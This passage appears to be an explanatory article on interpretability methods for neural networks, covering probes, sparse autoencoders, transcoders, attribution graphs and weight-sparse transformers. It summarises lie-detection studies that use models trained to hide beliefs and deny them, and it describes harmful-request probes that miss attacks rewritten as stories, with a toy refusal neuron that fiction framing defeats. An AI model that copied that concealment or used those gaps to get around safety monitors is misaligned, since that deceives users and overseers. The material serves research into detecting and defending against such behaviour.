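A probe identifies where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information doesn't make BERT's predictions worse, while removing part-of-speech information damages them far more than removing random directions does. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with the damage from removal.

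These predictions are unusually easy because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy before removal was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for removing random directions. BERT seems to use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word. The test covers only what happens after the chosen layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier.

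Removal can also take away too much. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions to remove the grammatical relations between words. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but it fell to 12.3% when they deleted 738 random directions, so this is weak evidence that BERT relies on those relations in particular.

A different test is to push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect coming factual errors in language models, but pushing along the probed direction did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. In all but the smallest models, the model's confidence in its own output detected errors at least as well as the probe did, although a probe can flag a likely error before the model has written anything.

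### Probing single neurons

An ordinary linear probe uses the activations of a whole layer, so it reveals little about individual neurons, which are the nodes of a neuron graph. Gurnee and colleagues restricted their probes to at most k neurons. With k = 1, they looked for the single neuron that best predicts a property, for more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

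A single-neuron probe's errors give clues about what the neuron detects. Suppose a test contains 1,000 French words, 250 of them nouns, and the neuron activates on exactly those nouns. Every word it picks out is French, so its precision is 100%, but it finds only a quarter of the French words, so its recall is 25%. This pattern suggests that the neuron detects something narrower than French. If it instead activates on all the French words and on 1,000 others, its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. It might then detect something broader, such as Romance languages, or it might respond to both French and something unrelated. Precision and recall would be the same in either case, so the researcher has to look at the other 1,000 words.

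Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to broad properties, such as whether a text is Python code. They also found that early layers represent compound words such as "social security" through combinations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. The weights supported this account. In toy models, superposition produces large incoming weights and negative biases, which keep a neuron off when it gets only a partial match. In the language models, the weights and biases suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

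### Detecting lies

Much recent work on probes is about detecting when a language model is lying. Since researchers can't easily observe a model's beliefs, they usually tell it to lie about facts it gets right in other conditions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 models this way, and all four tended to work better on more capable models.

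They then tested the detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One set of these models believes that the user is female. When translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, these models use feminine grammar for the speaker, but they deny knowing the user's gender if asked. The researchers know the denial is a lie because the models' written reasoning shows that they believe the user is female.

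Two of the detectors were activation probes. One follows a 2025 design from Apollo Research and is trained on true statements the model makes when instructed to be honest or deceptive. The other, Did-You-Lie, reads the activations at the model's yes or no answer to a follow-up question about whether it just lied. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

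| Probe | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe still tends to score lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy is close to guessing because the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary conversations no longer separates the two. The threshold also affected an earlier result. The original paper on this probe design reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues found and corrected an error in how the code set the threshold.

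The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers put the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt instead of training them into the model, the Apollo probe still scored near chance, so it probably doesn't recognise this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85 with the prompt, so training is the more likely cause of its decline. A language model that read the written reasoning did better than either probe, at 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie. They conclude that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes.

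Probes can also confuse lying with something that usually accompanies it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model gave the true one when answering as an ordinary assistant. This use of "lie" is debatable, since an actor playing a flat-earther isn't usually lying, but the false answer could mislead a user either way.

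Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested on Llama 3.3 70B seemed to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers all came with an ordinary prompt and the false ones with a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. When the researchers placed both the true and false answers after the character prompt, the AUROC of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually scored the false answer as more honest. The AUROC of a probe based on the Apollo design fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

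The researchers suspected that the probes were detecting whether the model followed instructions. In most training data, a lying model also goes against its training to be honest. So they made a test in which the right answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For example, a model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets might answer "(13)" or "[11]". Seven of the eight designs scored below 0.5 on this test, several below 0.1. The eighth scored 0.956, but only 0.196 when each answer followed its original prompt.

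Better training data helped. von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple facts, including cases where the model is told to give the wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.976 when both answers followed the character prompt. It scored perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, although they had designed its training data with those shortcuts in mind. Other shortcuts probably remain. In a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie did almost perfectly on all three shortcut tests but scored only 0.171 on the character test. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes negation as another possible shortcut, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" activate similar neurons.

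### Detecting harmful requests

Harmful requests are an easier target for probes, because people can label a request without knowing what the model believes. AI companies already use such probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was handling prompts much longer than those in the training data.

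A linear probe gives each token a score, and the simplest way to judge a prompt is to average the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack each score 3 and harmless tokens each score −1. If the prompt also has 100 harmless tokens, the average is 1. If it has 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, the same as for a harmless prompt. An alternative is to keep a moving average, which mostly reflects the last few tokens, and use its highest value. That finds short attacks, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a high value by accident.

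| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Same probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe that Kramár and colleagues selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The selected probe uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, with weights learned during training. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues recommend letting the probe decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to the language model. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

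Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors every conversation as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system in which a language model examined every conversation.

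A probe takes little computation because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. They also found that two language models' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with a language model's, so the probe adds more to a language model than a low-compute copy of that model would.

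A working probe can fail when developers update the model it reads. If an update raises every probe score by 2, the ranking of prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts may now score above the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that checking the ranking misses most damaging updates, while measuring the false-alarm rate on trusted harmless prompts at the threshold in use catches most of them.

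### Combining probes and weights

An invented example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a model refuses requests through a neuron

refuse = ReLU(2·weapon − 3·fiction)

where "weapon" is active when a request concerns weapons and "fiction" when it is framed as a story. A plain request for a weapon gives 2, and the model refuses. The same request framed as a story gives ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, and it doesn't. The weight of −3 reveals this weakness even if nobody has ever tried such a request.

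Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict refusals, using data with no stories about weapons. The probe can be right every time on this data by detecting weapons, so its accuracy doesn't reveal that the model fails to refuse when a request for weapons is framed as a story. A probe for weapons still works on those requests, because "weapon" is active even though the model doesn't refuse, so it is useful as a safeguard. The weights can't be used this way, since they are the same for every request. They also don't show how often people frame requests for weapons as stories.

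Reading the weight of −3 between the two neurons requires no labelled data, although identifying what the neurons represent requires activations. A researcher has to choose a property before training a probe for it, so probing can't reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to look for. A researcher reading weights can notice an unexpected strong connection and then work out what it means.

Researchers can also combine probing with reading weights. A probe on the residual stream reads a direction, so a researcher can treat it as an extra node in the neuron graph and compute its virtual weights. The weights from earlier neurons show which of them directly affect the probe's score, and the weights to later neurons show which of them would respond to a change along the probe's direction. But these virtual weights can include interference, and the probe's direction may differ from the one the network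 uses, so even a strong connection still needs to be checked with a removal test.

### Wiring diagrams of brains

Neuroscientists similarly ask how much of a brain's activity they can predict from its connectome, the map of its wiring. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built artificial networks with the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, networks of this kind predict the responses of real neurons in dozens of experiments, with only a handful of adjustable parameters.

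But a network's wiring alone often doesn't determine what it computes. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, point out that realistic models of brain networks have undetermined parameters even when they include the best available data on connections. In the XOR network, for example, if we know which units connect but not the weights or biases, the network could compute OR, AND or XOR. Recording its output for the inputs (0,1) and (1,1) distinguishes the three, because OR gives 1 and 1, AND gives 0 and 1, and XOR gives 1 and 0. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work with a similar result for larger networks, where recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine what the wiring does not.

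Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, used an artificial network that recognises handwritten digits to study how many neurons researchers need to record. They could approximate the network from considerably fewer than all of its neurons, and many recordings of small random subsets worked surprisingly well. They still concluded that neuroscientists would need to record many more neurons than they did at the time. Data that combine wiring and activity remain limited. The MICrONS project has mapped more than 200,000 cells and 523 million connections in a mouse's visual cortex and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons, but only about 12,000 neurons have both kinds of data, according to *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026).

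The comparison with neuroscience fails because neuroscientists need recordings partly to estimate parameters that a wiring map leaves out, whereas all of an artificial network's parameters are known. Anyone who has the network's files can compute every activation exactly for any input.

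## What do sparse autoencoders add, and when do they need the weights?

Activations are easy to compute, so researchers can collect hundreds of millions of them and use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for patterns. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't require them to name a property first. It produces a long list of candidate features, which may include some that nobody thought to look for.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

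An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, and the decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, the direction of one feature, and the matching number in z is that feature's activation. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x has numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise

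average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Training also keeps every dictionary entry at length 1. Otherwise, longer entries with smaller activations would reduce the penalty without changing x̂. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features instead. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

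The XOR network illustrates the penalty's effect. Its hidden layer takes the values (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1). A dictionary with one entry per neuron, (1,0) and (0,1), reconstructs all three exactly, but the state with both inputs on needs activations of 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3λ. If the second entry instead points along (2,1), that state needs a single activation of √5, which lowers the penalty to about 2.24λ. Reconstruction is still exact, so training favours a separate entry for "both on".

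Like neurons, the features come without names. Researchers usually label them the way OpenAI labelled neurons, by having a language model write an explanation of each feature from passages that activate it. Two common tests of an explanation take less computation than using it to predict every activation. In "detection", a language model uses the explanation to pick out passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether those tokens activate the feature.

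A dictionary learned this way describes activations on the training text, not the computation that produced them. For example, the XOR network and its altered copy have identical activations on the four binary inputs, so training an SAE on those inputs would give the same result for both.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered the network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired features across the two SAEs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its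 encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of features were shared between SAEs trained on a model smaller than Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

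Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on detection, compared with an average of 0.72. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

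The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller SAEs trained with the penalty above and found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that penalty than with TopK.

A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the disagreement matters less than the percentages imply. It estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but groups of them could still cover the same region of activation space in every run. For example, suppose one SAE describes a plane with three entries 120 degrees apart, and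 another uses the same three entries rotated by 60 degrees. The best match between an entry from each has a cosine of only 0.5, so none counts as shared, even though both sets describe the same plane.

This is somewhat reassuring if the goal is to learn what information is present, but less so if the goal is to draw a graph. Two researchers who open the same model file see the same neurons, but if each trains an SAE, many of their nodes may differ, along with every edge attached to those nodes.

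### Features with holes in them

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that the sparsity penalty itself causes a failure when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as (1,0) and adds (0,1) when the word is "short", so that "short" has activations of (1,1). An SAE with one entry for each feature uses two activations of 1 to rebuild "short", for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE whose second entry points along (1,1) uses one activation of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The second SAE has a lower loss, but its "starts with S" feature has to stay off for "short" because the more specific feature has absorbed the general one.

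Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a simulation with four features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it merged their directions as in the example above.

They then found it in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B seems to mean "starts with S", but it doesn't activate on the word "short", where a feature for that word activates instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for the letter S as the "starts with S" feature's direction is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After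 the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. No Gemma Scope SAE identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. Absorption is hard to notice from a feature's strongest examples because they all fit the label. Someone tracing a circuit would also see no contribution from the "starts with S" feature and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the first letter of "short".

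The SAE's own weights may help reveal absorption. In the two-dimensional example, the general feature's decoder is (1,0), but its encoder can be (1,−1), which gives 1 for most words that start with S and 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such mismatches between encoder and decoder, although mismatches can have other causes.

### Good scores for random networks

Researchers have no list of true features to check an SAE against, so they rely on indirect measures, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations and how well explanations of its features predict when those features activate. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these measures on untrained networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

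They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings. A language model then explained 100 features from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. In many settings, particularly in larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

One reason may be that a random network still receives text. A token normally enters as the same vector every time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on a single word and is easy to explain. In a control condition, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every appearance, and fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

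But in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In random models, they mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens. SAEs may therefore still find something learned in a trained model, but a high average score isn't evidence that they have.

Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse, keeping the language model intact and making part of the SAE random. In one version, the dictionary entries stayed at their random starting directions. In a looser version, training could move them as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder directions stayed fixed at random, so which inputs activated each feature was largely random too.

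| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The looser version is only partly random. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned from data, and the encoder is trained without restriction. But the gaps in the table are small, so we can't use these measures to tell whether training found the right directions.

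Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data so they could check whether the SAEs' directions matched the true features. They mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a similar design called BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. SAEs can therefore recover the true features under favourable conditions, but good reconstruction doesn't show that they have.

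### SAEs against plain probes

If the measures are unreliable, researchers can instead test whether SAEs help with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and used Gemma-2-9B for their main experiments. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They hoped a short list of meaningful features would help when training data was scarce or flawed.

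Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would have unfairly favoured SAEs. They chose first from five standard kinds of probe, then from the same five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were few, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

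Sparse autoencoder features often did worse than a standard probe when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that it would miss French.

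Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain it. SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the standard probes on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, they won on 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the standard probes could also combine information from the whole prompt.

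Results are similar for deception detection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares SAE features with ordinary activations at one layer of Gemma-2-27B and finds no clear gain. The exception is a setting with harm-related pressure, where SAE features seem to help separate deception from other safety-related signals.

These results count against using an SAE when someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, while an SAE probe loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Kantamneni and colleagues don't reject SAEs altogether, and point to earlier studies in which SAE features helped to remove a bias from a classifier and to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences, although each study covered only one case.

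The case for SAEs is stronger for exploring data. One feature in the probing study seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. The researchers suspected that the labels were wrong, so they had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences. The majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. A standard probe could have led to the same discovery, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Someone exploring data this way can also use the existing feature labels for many public SAEs.

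*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) proposes also using the SAE directions an input activates to recognise when it is unlike a model's training data. It reports that removing some of these directions makes a language model more resistant to harmful adversarial inputs without weakening its general reasoning.

### Transcoders

None of these uses requires knowing how the network computes one feature from another. An SAE's dictionary isn't enough to work that out, because an MLP layer with thousands of neurons may lie between the two features.

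Suppose that p and q are SAE features before an MLP layer, r is one after it, and a single neuron connects them:

n = ReLU(p − q)

r = 2n

Raising p from 1 to 2 raises r from 2 to 4 if q is 0, but has no effect if q is 5, so the strength of the connection from p to r depends on the input. In a real network, the path may run through many neurons, since SAE features usually combine many of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later feature on one input. That experiment can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones sometimes fail to.

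A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to produce the MLP layer's output instead of rebuilding its own input:

average of ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output. A transcoder is an MLP layer with more neurons than the original, but only a few are active at once, so it can replace the original layer. In the small example, it could have a feature that computes ReLU(p − q), with an incoming weight of 1 from p and −1 from q. Both weights are fixed, and the dependence on the input now comes from the feature's own ReLU.

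Each transcoder feature writes to the residual stream along its decoder vector d and reads from it along its encoder vector e. Virtual weights between features work as they do between neurons, so, leaving aside layer normalisation, feature i's direct effect on a feature j in a later layer is

effect of i on j = a_i · (d_i · e_j)

where a_i is feature i's activation. Suppose d_i is (1, 0, 2) and e_j is (0.5, −1, 1). Their dot product is 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5, and it is the same for every input. If a_i is 3, feature i adds 7.5 to feature j's total. If another feature contributes −2 and the bias is −4, the total is 1.5, so feature j activates at 1.5. On an input where a_i is 0.4, feature i adds only 1, the total is −5, and feature j stays off.

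This formula joins the two approaches, because one factor comes from the weights and the other from the activations.

Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix gives every token a score, as it does with a neuron's incoming weights. For one feature in GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any text, they concluded that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

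Transcoder features don't seem to be harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, researchers examined 50 of each and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

But the weights a researcher reads this way belong to the transcoder, not to the original model. The transcoder learned them from activations on a dataset and only approximates the MLP layer. It also has the same penalty as an SAE, so the argument for absorption should apply to it too. The dot products can also include interference.

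### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to follow a model's computation on a single prompt. In this version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graph of how features affect one another, because a property that persists through many layers doesn't need a new feature in each.

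Researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Errors also build up from layer to layer.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections. They add the transcoder's errors back as extra nodes, and they fix the attention proportions and the scaling from layer normalisation at the values the original model used. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and features affect each other's totals linearly. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

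A = a_s · w

where w adds up all the linear paths between them, including paths through attention heads. Unlike the dot product between two transcoder features, w can change from prompt to prompt, because the attention proportions do. The edges into a feature add up to its total before the nonlinearity.

In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that already has an N.

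The full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The added errors would make any transcoder match the model exactly on one prompt, so an exact match doesn't prove that the graph shows the model's real mechanism. To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model. Later features and the output generally changed as the graph predicted, with some deviations. The error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain whatever passes through them.

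The graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does. In the acronym example, "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers think this is because it mainly affects attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns in terms of pairs of features.

Ameisen and colleagues note that the method can use ordinary MLP neurons as nodes, without a transcoder, and still give useful results. In 2025 Anthropic made the method available for popular open models. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, describes the graphs as partially revealing the steps behind an output. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs and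 many labelled features.

### Labelling features from their weights

The nodes in these graphs usually get their labels from activating passages. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, asked how far the weights could do this job. Their method, WeightLens, labels transcoder features without a text dataset or a language model to write explanations. It works from the first layer to the last, in three steps:

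1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix, and keep tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model.
2. Compute the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, keep those at least 3 standard deviations from the average, and add the tokens in those features' labels to the list.
3. Run the model on each listed token alone, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

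The third step uses activations, though only from single tokens. This step is needed because a large weight can be interference. For example, one of the strongest connections to a feature about insects that live on plants came from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

The second step can succeed where the first fails. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on forms of the word "all", but its highest-scoring tokens include "Penh" and "Gaulle", which don't activate it. It also has a very strong weight from a layer-18 feature whose highest-scoring tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", so WeightLens takes the label from that earlier feature. The layer-18 feature is also one of the two largest contributors in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all".

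Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these labels with two sets made from activating passages. Clarity measures whether a language model can use the label to write text that activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether natural text that fits the label activates the feature more than other text does. On features that respond to particular tokens, WeightLens generally matched or beat the activation-based labels on both measures. It did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature activates only on text that fits its label. A list of tokens can be accurate but omit much of what activates a feature.

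WeightLens found a label that passed the third step for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, it worked best in early layers and worst in the middle, where many features depend on context. One Gemma feature activates on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. A feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates it on its own, so WeightLens discards both. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature both on its own and in text but is unrelated to plotting. Activation-based labels also tended to be poor for features that WeightLens couldn't label, so these features may simply be harder to describe.

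For such features, the researchers developed a second method, CircuitLens, which combines weights with activations. It starts from passages that activate a feature and uses the weights of attention heads to find which earlier tokens contributed. It then hides the rest of the passage, groups passages with similar contributors, and has a language model describe each group.

Looking at the tokens that contribute to a feature's activation can reveal a pattern that the activating tokens don't show. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma activates on nouns with no obvious connection. The contributing tokens include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature detects references to something specific or already mentioned. CircuitLens also looks at which output tokens a feature promotes. A feature in layer 21 activates on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce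 phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

The quality of CircuitLens's labels still depends on the dataset. The labels were best with 2.3 billion tokens of text, but labels made from 24 million tokens were competitive with activation-based labels made from the larger dataset. Adding tokens from WeightLens made the results less sensitive to the choice of dataset.

The groups also show that some transcoder features are polysemantic. In layer 7, passages that activated a feature fell into an average of 4.5 groups with different contributors, compared with 1.05 in the first layer. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that the grouping may sometimes be too fine, so a feature with several groups doesn't always represent several concepts. All the labelling methods, including those based on activations, were poor at predicting how changing a feature would affect the model's output. The researchers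 attribute this partly to other features making up for a change in one, and suggest testing several features together or whole circuits instead.

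## Can a network be trained so that its weights are readable?

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders look for readable nodes in a network that nobody trained to be readable. Filtering the connections of such a network has limits too, since it left Turner and colleagues with about 50 million virtual weights in a small model. Some researchers therefore change the network itself. Weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that people can follow them one at a time, while bilinear MLPs use a nonlinearity simple enough to analyse exactly. (The Dragon Hatchling architecture makes a different set of changes.)

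### Training with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training started with all the weights in use, and the number kept fell steadily over the first half. A weight at zero still got updates, so it could become nonzero again if an update made it large enough.

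Most of the models have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. The researchers also allow at most a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. They leave one part dense, a table that adds a score for every possible next token based only on the current token. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

An ordinary transformer works equally well if its residual stream is rotated and its weights are adjusted to match, but a sparse one would need more connections. Suppose a neuron reads only the first of two coordinates, with incoming weights (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, it would need weights of about (0.71, 0.71), and so two connections instead of one. Training with a limited number of connections therefore favours some coordinates over others, which is why Gao and colleagues can use the individual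 coordinates, or residual channels, as nodes.

Sparsity should also remove most interference. In a dense model, almost every pair of neurons has a nonzero virtual weight, because each neuron writes to and reads from every dimension of the stream. In a sparse model, if one neuron writes to four random channels out of 2,048 and another reads from four random channels, they have about a 0.8% chance of sharing a channel. If they share none, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero.

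### Finding the circuit for a task

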